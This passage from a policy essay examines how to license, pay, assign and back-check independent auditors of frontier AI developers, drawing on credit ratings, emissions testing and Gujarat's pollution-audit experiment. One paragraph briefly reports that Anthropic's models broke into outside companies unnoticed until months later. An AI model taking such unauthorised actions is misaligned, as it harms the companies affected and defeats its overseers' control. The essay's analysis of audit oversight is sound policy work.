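With only six developers, there cannot be a queue of thousands. Three auditors could handle the 12 audits a year that the federal proposals might create.

The shortage would be in particular skills. Suppose officials designated five AI auditors but only one could assess biological risk. That auditor would have to do all 12 biological assessments, and if it had a conflict of interest with a developer, that developer would have nobody to hire for the work. The total number of designated auditors would hide this problem, so officials would need to count how many could work in each field for each developer.

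Licensing auditors could also take too long. The EU took 14 months from opening applications to designating its first notified body, even though certifiers of medical devices had decades of experience and many established technical standards. Officials licensing AI auditors would have to write criteria for a field that hasn't agreed on its methods. If a law required licensed auditors but kept the six-month deadline in Anthropic's proposal, developers might have nobody to hire in time. Illinois avoids this delay because it requires no licence.

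If AI auditors weren't ready when a law took effect, regulators would have to delay new models or waive the audits, and they would probably come under heavy pressure to waive them. The EU had good reason to extend its medical device deadlines, because patients needed the devices. Developers would say that customers needed their models too. They would also have less reason to help new auditors qualify if a shortage of auditors let them skip the audit.

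Lawmakers could reduce this risk by opening applications well before the duty to buy audits begins, and by giving provisional approval to firms that pass the basic checks. They could also phase in the duty one field at a time, beginning with security if several firms were ready to do that work. Waiting for at least two or three auditors in each field would avoid an early monopoly, but it would let a slow designation body delay the law indefinitely. Lawmakers could prevent that by setting a fixed final date and having public auditors ready to do any work that private firms could not.

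## Does competition between auditors make them more lenient?

Once officials have approved several auditors, a developer can hire the one most likely to give it a favourable result. This practice, called auditor shopping, gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Competition can also lead auditors to charge less and develop better methods. In other markets, checkers became more lenient when clients wanted only a pass, but at least one new checker succeeded by being stricter.

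### The case for competing regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) is the main proposal for a competitive market. Jack Clark was working at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, two of the companies such a market would regulate.

In their plan, the government decides what result it wants, and private firms work out how to achieve it. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. Every company that makes them would have to hire a licensed private regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because each would have to prove to the government that its clients met the target to get and keep its licence. The government could check this itself, for example by trying to hack drones that a regulator had approved.

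Clark and Hadfield expect the prospect of profit to draw safety researchers out of AI companies and into start-ups that build better ways to regulate AI. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose each other's cheating. To keep the market competitive, the government would make it easy to switch regulators and might limit each one's share of clients. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a later revision that a law journal published in 2026, still says that companies should have to buy regulation and that governments should promote competition. It also says that such markets won't work everywhere.

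This plan suits frontier AI poorly. A government can't compare auditors by how many catastrophes their clients cause, as it could with car accidents. Clark and Hadfield themselves warn that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI. They also argue that a government would find five or ten private regulators easier to supervise than 1,000 companies, but this advantage disappears when there are only six developers.

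A limit on market share would also cause problems. If six equal developers each bought one audit a year and no auditor could serve more than 40% of them, each auditor could serve two, so the market would need three auditors. In the earlier hypothetical example, six audits a year supported only two auditors. A strict auditor that had reached its limit would also have to turn developers away, and they might go to a more lenient rival.

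### Freedman against Scholl

In 2026, Andrew Freedman of Fathom defended a similar system of licensed IVOs in the magazine Transformer. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers would opt in to gain public trust and greater legal certainty.

Freedman and Hadfield's best argument for outside auditors, in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), is that letting labs check themselves is worse. They point out that nobody noticed at the time when Anthropic's models broke into outside companies. Anthropic found out months later by searching its own records, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Even a lenient auditor might improve on that.

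In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman rely on licences to keep IVOs strict. Several IVOs would compete for licences to verify each safety claim, and they would have to show that their methods were credible and independent. The government could revoke licences on the same grounds as in Ohio's bill. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and large customers could refuse to buy from unverified ones.

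The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replied that the US government had also certified credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and many risky packages received the top rating. If an agency's analyst objected, the bank could take the package to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to inflate its ratings would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for agencies that did inflate them came years later and never threatened their survival.

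Scholl also doubts that customers will demand strict audits. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but some AI buyers may see light oversight as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features. Choosing IVOs at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition supposed to make IVOs improve. Otherwise, he expects them to check the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as they can.

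The threat to revoke licences is less believable when there are few auditors. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. An agency that had licensed only three frontier AI auditors would be similarly reluctant to close one, especially if it were the only one able to test for biological risk. Licensing more auditors would make the threat more believable, but it would also give developers more auditors to shop among.

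Freedman's point about insurers is more promising, because an insurer that trusts a lenient auditor can lose money. But Ohio's bill, like an early version of SB 813, would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care. That legal protection would give a developer worried mainly about lawsuits a strong reason to choose a lenient IVO.

### When auditor shopping pays

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modeled this problem in credit ratings. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) reports that in their model an agency may overstate quality when more investors are naive. Clients can't shop around when there is only one agency, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites the version of the model published in 2012 as one of several in which a monopoly can serve society better than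 two competing firms.

A simpler calculation shows what an AI auditor has to weigh. Leniency pays financially when:

chance of losing the client by being honest × profit from that client > chance of exposure × profit lost if exposed

As an invented example, suppose an auditor expects $6 million in profit over three years from a developer, then finds a serious problem there. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would leave after a bad report, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. If being exposed as lenient would cost it $20 million of other business, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 15%.

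Suppose new rivals raise the chance of losing the client to 80% and take half of the auditor's other business. Honesty then costs the auditor $4.8 million, while exposure would cost it only its remaining $10 million of other business, so leniency pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 48%. By contrast, a sole auditor loses no business by being honest if the law requires audits.

Reputation therefore restrains an auditor most when it has many other clients and its leniency is likely to be exposed, which is rarely true of a new frontier AI auditor. Reputation may restrain such an auditor even less because few frontier AI audits are simple. Doherty and colleagues cite a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which reputation keeps rating agencies honest only if much of their income comes from rating simple assets.

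Shopping for an auditor can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If a developer could secretly commission three independent audits and publish only the most favorable, there would be a 49% chance that at least one missed the flaw. Full audits are too slow and expensive for this to happen often, but a developer could talk to three auditors and hire the one whose plan looked least likely to find problems.

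### Bond ratings after Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P dominated credit ratings until Fitch became a serious third competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, treated Fitch's growth as a natural experiment. As competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the yields that investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults, which suggests that the higher ratings reflected lower quality rather than safer borrowers.

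Fitch didn't grow at random, so something else could have caused part of the change. Which newcomer gains market share may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS did, even though DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

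Established credit rating agencies have cited the risk of leniency to argue against new competitors. Doherty and colleagues quote Moody's chief executive, who told the SEC in 2002 that new agencies had tried to attract clients with higher ratings. He had an interest in saying so, but later evidence on Fitch partly supports him.

### Car emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much, and drivers can choose any of them. Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, which averaged 1.6 per garage. They compared pass rates, controlling for the cars' model, age and mileage and for the garages' neighbourhoods.

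Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had about six rivals.

Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency, though Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. Garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, did not have higher pass rates when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing these customers was costly because garages earn much more from repairs than from an $11 or $27 test.

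Competition had almost no effect when the test was hard to manipulate. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer just before the test, but this also resets indicators that take time to become ready again. The rules allowed two unready indicators for cars from 2000 or earlier and one for newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had essentially no effect on that of newer cars.

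New garages with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones, with a pass rate almost a percentage point lower. But each additional rival raised a new garage's pass rate about four times as much as an established garage's. On these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby. A new AI auditor will probably have fewer rivals than that, but each client will matter far more to it than one driver matters to a garage.

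Competition was associated with leniency over the period despite state enforcement. In 2010, the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 garages' licences and suspended another 109.

Because New York fixed the price of a test, garages couldn't compete by offering discounts. AI auditors can compete on price, which might reduce the pressure to be lenient. But an auditor can also cut its fee by checking less, which is the outcome Scholl fears.

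### A stricter newcomer in insurance

S&P took the opposite approach when it began rating insurance companies, a market A.M. Best had dominated for decades. S&P gave full ratings to 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and to more than 250 by the end of the decade.

Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. They found that an insurer had to be financially stronger to get a given grade from S&P than a similar one from A.M. Best. They also accounted for insurers choosing whether to seek a second rating. Those that sought one were stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade.

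This makes sense because A.M. Best's grades were broad. Suppose, with invented figures, that insurers with an A grade have between a 0.2% and a 1% chance of failing within a year. Customers who know only the grade will assume an average risk of about 0.6%. An insurer with a risk of 0.2% can gain by paying a stricter agency to show that it is safer than other A-rated insurers, while one with a risk of 1% would rather be grouped with them. S&P could therefore attract the stronger insurers by being strict, and A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information.

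A strict rating was worth paying for because some customers cared about strictness. Companies that buy insurance usually require a highly rated insurer, and brokers often won't recommend one that A.M. Best rates below A-. Most insurers also didn't have to give up A.M. Best to hire S&P. In 2000, A.M. Best rated 94.7% of insurers and S&P rated 27.5%, so at least four-fifths of the insurers S&P rated also had an A.M. Best rating.

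### Which market does frontier AI resemble?

| | Car emissions tests | Bond ratings as Fitch grew | Insurer ratings as S&P entered | Frontier AI audits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Drivers | Mostly the borrowers | Insurers | Developers or donors |
| Who relies on the result? | The state | Investors | Business customers and brokers | Officials and the public, who see little of the evidence |
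| Do mistakes come to light soon? | Rarely | Often only after years | When an insurer fails | After months, or perhaps never |
| Does being strict attract clients? | No | Apparently not much | Yes, the stronger insurers | Only if someone rewards developers for it |
| What happened to standards? | Looser with more rivals | Looser at the two incumbents | Stricter at the newcomer | Unknown |

The client paid in all three older markets, so client payment alone doesn't explain why the results differed. Clients can also withhold access, which METR worried about losing even though it takes no fees. A consulting company that hopes to sell a developer other services has the same incentive as a garage that hopes to sell repairs. Having officials assign auditors, or paying auditors from a shared fund, would weaken these incentives more directly than adding competitors.

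Individual auditors may have financial reasons to be lenient, such as owning shares in a developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell such shares, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The first rule seems more practical for now, because few qualified people have worked outside the industry.

The people who rely on an audit can reward strict auditors, but only if a mistake would hurt them and they can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Insurers and large customers are the best candidates. Investors may be less helpful. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because borrowers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. Similarly, a developer's shareholders might not want a critical safety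 audit just before a share sale.

The main weakness of frontier AI here is that auditors' mistakes are slow to come to light, so officials would have to look for them by repeating parts of audits. New York's experience suggests that occasional checks would not be enough. But with only 12 audits a year, an agency could repeat part of every one.

The results for newer cars suggest that competition is also safer when auditors have little discretion. Auditors could compete to run a standard hacking test, for example, because an official can reproduce the results. Letting them compete to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough would be riskier, because a lenient judgement is hard to distinguish from an honest disagreement.

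S&P could be strict with insurers because it already had a reputation in bond ratings. A ten-person security firm has no such reputation, and a harsh first report might drive away its second client. It would have a better chance of selling a strict audit to a developer that had already passed an ordinary one and wanted to show that its security was better than its rivals'. The newcomer's audit would then add to the first one instead of replacing it, so the developer couldn't use the newcomer to escape a stricter incumbent.

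## Who should choose and pay the auditors?

A frontier developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can punish a strict one by going elsewhere, as drivers in New York could with a strict garage. A field experiment in India tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could ban auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile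 plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At the price factories paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

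- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they were not the auditors' rivals.
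- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also ran back-checks on factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For fine airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

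The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which gave them good reason to improve. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Accurate audits of AI developers would change the developers' behavior less if no official acted on the results.

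Some auditors still cheated under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, but only 14% of the back-check readings fell there.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. To find out, the researchers would have needed more groups, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no back-checks. They found signs that accuracy pay helped on its own, but that evidence doesn't come from the randomized comparison.

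In the experiment's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors. The three-year limit applied to both groups, so that kind of rotation had not been enough to keep auditors honest.

The higher fee probably wasn't enough either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per factory than the old way of working, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing readings would have earned more than an honest one, unless a back-check exposed the false readings.

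Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. If factories had kept choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have won business despite the back-checks. If the fee hadn't covered the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would have had to skimp on it. And without back-checks, a factory could have bribed a well-paid auditor.

Pollution is easier to audit than AI, because it has numerical limits and someone else can repeat the measurement a few days later. The experiment is therefore better evidence for assigning and back-checking standard tests than for handling a whole frontier AI audit that way.

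### A shared fund for AI audits

Kalkar and colleagues propose a permanent fund for AI audits. A law would require developers to pay into it in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how many model families they have, how often these change and how complex they are to assess. An administrator would then choose and pay the auditors. The administrator would be part of the body that designates auditors but have separate management, and neither developers nor auditors would help run it. An outside public body would approve its budget and fees.

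In the United States, listed companies and brokers already pay compulsory fees that fund the board overseeing their accountants, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their drugs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers pay the fund $12 million a year. The two largest pay $3 million each and the other four pay $1.5 million each. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the money among five accounts:

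| Account | Invented budget |
|---|---|
| Audits | $8.4 million |
| Reserve for repeat tests, incidents and disputes | $1.2 million |
| Shared methods and new auditors | $1.2 million |
| Public reports on overall findings | $0.4 million |
| Administration | $0.8 million |

One developer is now due for an audit of how it protects its model weights, and the administrator asks for bids. Developers and auditors may comment on the technical content of the request, but a committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules chooses the auditor. Each bidder submits a plan that lists its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs. The committee first checks each bidder's competence, staffing and security, then compares prices only among those that pass. The scores here are also invented.

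| Bidder | Competence (pass mark 70) | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large consulting company | 85 | $900,000 | Excluded because it sells the developer other services |
| Established AI evaluator | 88 | $650,000 | Qualifies |
| Ten-person security firm | 78 | $500,000 | Qualifies |
| General software tester | 55 | $250,000 | Fails on competence |

If the committee always chose the highest score, the established evaluator would win every time. If it always chose the lowest price, bidders would have a reason to promise the least work that could pass. Kalkar and colleagues want "transparent rotation or competitive selection" that favours neither incumbents nor price alone. The choice between the two matters a lot to a newcomer like the security firm. Under rotation, the firm gets the job if the established evaluator did the last one. Under competitive selection, the committee would also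 consider reviews of each bidder's earlier audits, and the firm has none. Competitive selection would need a rule that a missing record counts neither for nor against a bidder.

The developer can object to the security firm if it can document a conflict of interest or a gap in the firm's qualifications, but it can't ask for the established evaluator just because it prefers that one.

The firm then does the audit and receives its $500,000 in stages, say $150,000 after collecting the data, $150,000 after handing over evidence that others can inspect, and $200,000 after the final report. Before each payment, the administrator checks that certified staff did the work and followed the plan, but it doesn't need to see the findings. The firm earns the same however many faults it finds. If the developer disputes a finding, another designated auditor reviews it, and the reserve pays for the review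 so that neither side can block it.

Payment in stages creates a problem for small firms. If collecting the data takes three months and costs $50,000 a month, the security firm must spend $150,000 before it receives any payment. A consulting company would hardly notice the delay. The fund could solve this by paying part of the fee when it approves the plan.

The account for shared methods and new auditors would give time-limited grants for training, tests of auditors' skill, and reusable methods. The officials who award the grants would have no say over audit contracts, so they couldn't favour firms they had already funded. Others could use the funded work on equal terms. Sharing on these terms suits software and training materials but not secret test questions. To build its own tests, a newcomer would probably need a different kind of grant or a secure way to share questions among auditors.

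A fund could also set a fixed fee, as in Gujarat, instead of comparing prices. This could support more auditors. In the earlier invented example, six audits a year supported only two firms because competition cut the margin on each audit from $3 million to $2 million. If the fund kept the margin at $3 million, the total margin would be $18 million a year, enough to cover the fixed costs of four firms at $4 million each. But developers would pay $6 million a year more than with two competing firms, and auditors would have less reason to find cheaper methods.

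### How rotation gives a newcomer its first contract

When British companies had to put their audits out to bid, they mostly moved from one Big Four firm to another. The companies still chose their own auditors, so rotation created openings but did not ensure that smaller firms got any of the work. An administrator who chooses the auditors can assign some audits to smaller firms.

Suppose six developers each keep an auditor for three years, and two of them change auditors each year. Three established auditors share the work when the security firm qualifies as a fourth. If auditors are assigned from a queue and the firm joins at the back, two incumbents get the first year's openings and the firm gets its first contract in the second year. If each opening goes to the qualified auditor with the fewest current clients, the firm gets a contract in the first year. Either way, it can tell investors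 and potential employees roughly when its income will start. It couldn't do that if developers chose their own auditors, because they might never choose it.

The cost is that each new auditor has to learn how the developer works. It must find out where the company keeps its records, which of them are unreliable and whom to ask. Suppose this takes eight weeks in the first audit and two weeks in each later one. The average cost depends on how long the auditor stays:

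| Years with the same developer | Average weeks a year spent learning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 |

On these invented figures, three-year terms cost half as much as changing auditors every year, and extending the terms further saves much less. Longer terms would also leave fewer openings for newcomers. With ten-year terms, six developers would produce an opening only about every 20 months.

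A new auditor may also hear less from staff, who might hide problems from a stranger that they would share with an auditor they have known for years. Newcomers can sometimes learn quickly. METR's employee found the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks, but he was working inside the company with its help. Nobody has yet measured what frontier AI auditors lose when they change clients.

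When a developer changes auditors, the outgoing auditor could reduce the loss of knowledge by handing its evidence to the new one or working alongside it for a month. The new auditor should still choose some tests before reading the old report, or it may miss the same problems. Developers could change their security auditor one year and their model tester the next, so one of the two always knows the company.

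### Should auditors earn more for catching problems?

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) shows how paying auditors for each problem they find could fail to reward strictness. It uses a mathematical model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whoever is doing best.

There are 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and a government decides how to reward the auditors. Each auditor is either careful or careless. In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a careless one never does, but being careful costs one unit more. The government can't tell them apart in advance. The companies can, and each follows one of three strategies:

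- It is always safe.
- It is always unsafe.
- It is safe only when it has a careful auditor.

The companies compete in pairs to be first to market with a new AI system. A company that cuts corners on safety moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow to half the safe company's speed.

A careful auditor makes it much less risky for a company to be safe. Ignoring a small short-term payoff that doesn't affect the results, two companies earn 49 units each if both are safe and 30 each if both are unsafe. If only one is safe and the auditor is careless, the safe company loses the race and ends up with −1. With a careful auditor, it would earn 39 on average, because the auditor often catches and slows its rival.

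Strategies spread by imitation. A randomly chosen player compares its payoff with that of another auditor or company like itself, then copies the other's strategy with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

Here *d* is how much more the other player earns, and β is how strongly players respond to that difference. If both earn the same, the chance of copying is 50%. Very occasionally, a player tries a new strategy at random, which either takes over the player's whole group or dies out. Bova et al. calculate how much time the two groups spend in each combination of strategies over the long run.

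They compare two ways for the government to pay auditors. The first pays only for catching an unsafe company. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, an earlier version of the paper, called this a bounty. The second, which they call a vigilant incentive, pays every auditor but takes the money back if an unsafe company gets past it. With a payment of 1.2 units, auditors earn:

| What companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
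|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a careful auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful auditor always earns less than a careless one. Raising the bounty to two units would help only for a while. A careful auditor would then earn 0.2 units from companies that were always unsafe, but companies would notice that it was careful and start behaving safely. The auditor would then have no unsafe companies to catch and would lose one unit on every audit. Auditors would stop investing in better tests, and companies would go back to behaving unsafely.

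The vigilant incentive rewards auditors for preventing unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. If companies are safe only with a careful auditor, that auditor keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while the careless one has to give its payment back. Being careful pays under these conditions if:

payment > extra cost of being careful / (1 − *p*²)

where *p* is a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If being careful costs $1 million more and careless auditors catch nobody, the payment must be more than $1 million. If they catch half of unsafe companies, it must be more than $1.33 million, because they get to keep the money more often.

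The payment is only one of the conditions. Careful auditors must also catch unsafe companies often enough that companies change their behaviour. If companies are unsafe whatever the auditor does, careful auditors lose money under both schemes. And the government must later find out, without the auditor's help, when an unsafe company has passed its audit. This is hard in frontier AI, but back-checks like those in Gujarat would help, because officials wouldn't have to wait for an accident.

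Even then, careful auditors don't completely replace careless ones. If companies always behave safely, a careless auditor earns 1.2 units and a careful one only 0.2, so some auditors become careless and unsafe companies return.

The scheme also works less well when there are few AI companies. With ten companies instead of 50, careful auditors become less common where they are most needed, and six would probably be worse. Cutting the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but the model leaves out competition for clients, so this doesn't show that a market with few auditors would work well.

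Mixing the two schemes isn't safe, because the system breaks down if a fifth of the money goes on bounties. Bova et al. warn that a reputation system can also act as a hidden bounty if auditors get more work for catching more companies. A shared fund's committee reviewing the security firm's past work should therefore ask whether the firm tested properly, not how many faults it found. Otherwise, an auditor of a safe developer would have a reason to exaggerate its findings.

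### Would anyone sign up?

Bova et al. acknowledge that a vigilant incentive may deter auditors, because missing one unsafe company could risk their whole business. The model largely avoids this problem by assuming that careless auditors would earn no more elsewhere. In reality, auditors' staff could get well-paid jobs with developers.

The risk would be worst for small firms. If the security firm had to return its $500,000 fee a year later because a back-check found a flaw it had missed, it might already have spent the money on salaries. Careful auditors would face this risk too, since even they miss 40% of unsafe companies in the model.

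Gujarat's accuracy pay was gentler, since the least accurate auditors still received two-thirds of what the most accurate ones did. In both years, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed. An AI fund could in the same way hold back $100,000 of the security firm's fee until after a back-check. The fund would keep the money only if the firm had skipped agreed work or reported something false, not if the firm had worked carefully and missed something hard to find.

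A small holdback would not be enough by itself. Suppose a careless audit saves the firm $200,000 and a back-check has a 50% chance of exposing it. To make carelessness unprofitable, the firm must stand to lose more than $400,000 if caught. With $100,000 held back, it must also stand to lose more than $300,000 from future contracts. It has those contracts to lose only if it expects regular work through rotation.

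### Objections to a central administrator

A developer that gained influence over the administrator could get lenient auditors for years. The administrator could also harm a newcomer more than any single developer could, because a firm it dislikes would lose all six developers as potential clients, not just one. The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues makes this danger somewhat worse by placing the fund inside the body that designates auditors, though under separate management.

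Rules against conflicts of interest will not remove the risk, because many people who know enough to compare bids will have worked for a developer or an auditor. Bova et al. argue that a developer would find it harder to win over many private auditors than one regulator, but this protection is weak when there are only three or four auditors. A random draw among qualified bidders would help more. Officials would still decide who qualified, but they couldn't choose the winner from among those bidders. Publishing each bidder's scores would make bias in the qualification decisions easier to spot.

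The administrator may also know less than the developer about which auditors are competent. A developer may have watched an auditor miss an obvious fault or leave a laptop unlocked, while the administrator has seen only the auditor's paperwork. This mattered less in Gujarat, where every certified auditor took the same standard measurements.

Kalkar and colleagues deal with this by hearing documented objections. It would be better to require evidence and let the committee decide than to let developers reject one candidate without giving reasons. The latter would be simpler, but with three candidates each developer could remove the strictest. Through back-checks, the administrator would gradually learn for itself which auditors do good work.

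The most practical objection to random assignment is that it needs enough qualified auditors. The experiment in Gujarat drew on dozens of audit firms. Suppose only three can do a particular AI audit, and each has an independent one-in-three chance of a conflict of interest with the developer. In 26% of cases, at most one would be free, so the assignment could not be random. With six auditors, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

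A fund could start with fields that already have several capable firms, such as security, and use public auditors where there are too few. Where only one private auditor was available, a fixed fee would stop it from setting its own price. The fund would still need back-checks, because the auditor would know that nobody could replace it.

### Cheaper steps

A compulsory fund needs a law, a committee and several years of preparation. Other arrangements could start sooner.

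| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Does it need a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor funding | Usually the developer | Donors | No |
| Public contract | A public body | Taxpayers | Not if the developer agrees to take part |
| Voluntary trust | Trustees, if developers allow it | Developers | No |
| Review ordered by a regulator | The regulator or the developer | The developer | Usually |
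| Compulsory fund | An administrator | Developers | Yes |

An auditor funded by donors doesn't depend on a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission, as METR's worry about losing access showed. Donors also tend to support organisations they know, but they could do more for competition by paying for newcomers' first audits. A $500,000 audit by the security firm would cost less than 1% of what donors committed to METR in 2026.

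Public contracts are probably the better first step for newcomers. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could hire the security firm for part of their own testing. The firm would gain experience, and officials would see how good it was before writing rules for a permanent system. Three such contracts at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. Each test would still need the developer's consent, and a future government could cut the budget, so a firm couldn't rely on these contracts forever.

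Developers could also set up a trust themselves. Meta, for example, pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The board reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends one early, so Meta can't easily dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision. But the board still depends on Meta to keep adding money, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. A trust for AI auditors would have the same weakness, and developers might refuse to let the trustees choose the auditors.

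Joint funding by governments and developers would reduce that dependence. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US government and carmakers, and uses separate committees to oversee the research and to review it. If governments paid part of an AI audit trust's budget, the trust wouldn't have to close as soon as developers lost interest.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo an independent review at the firm's own expense. The regulator can choose the reviewer or leave that to the firm. A similar power over AI developers would need no central fund, and a regulator could use it to give new auditors specialised work. But the regulator would order reviews only when it had a concern, so the work would be too irregular to sustain a small auditor.

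A donor or public body could also try Gujarat's approach on a small scale by randomly assigning auditors to half of the audits in one field and back-checking every audit. If false reports were as common as in Gujarat, six audits a year under each system would produce about 1.7 false reports a year where developers chose the auditor and 0.4 where they didn't. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the trial would need to run for several years or include developers in several countries.
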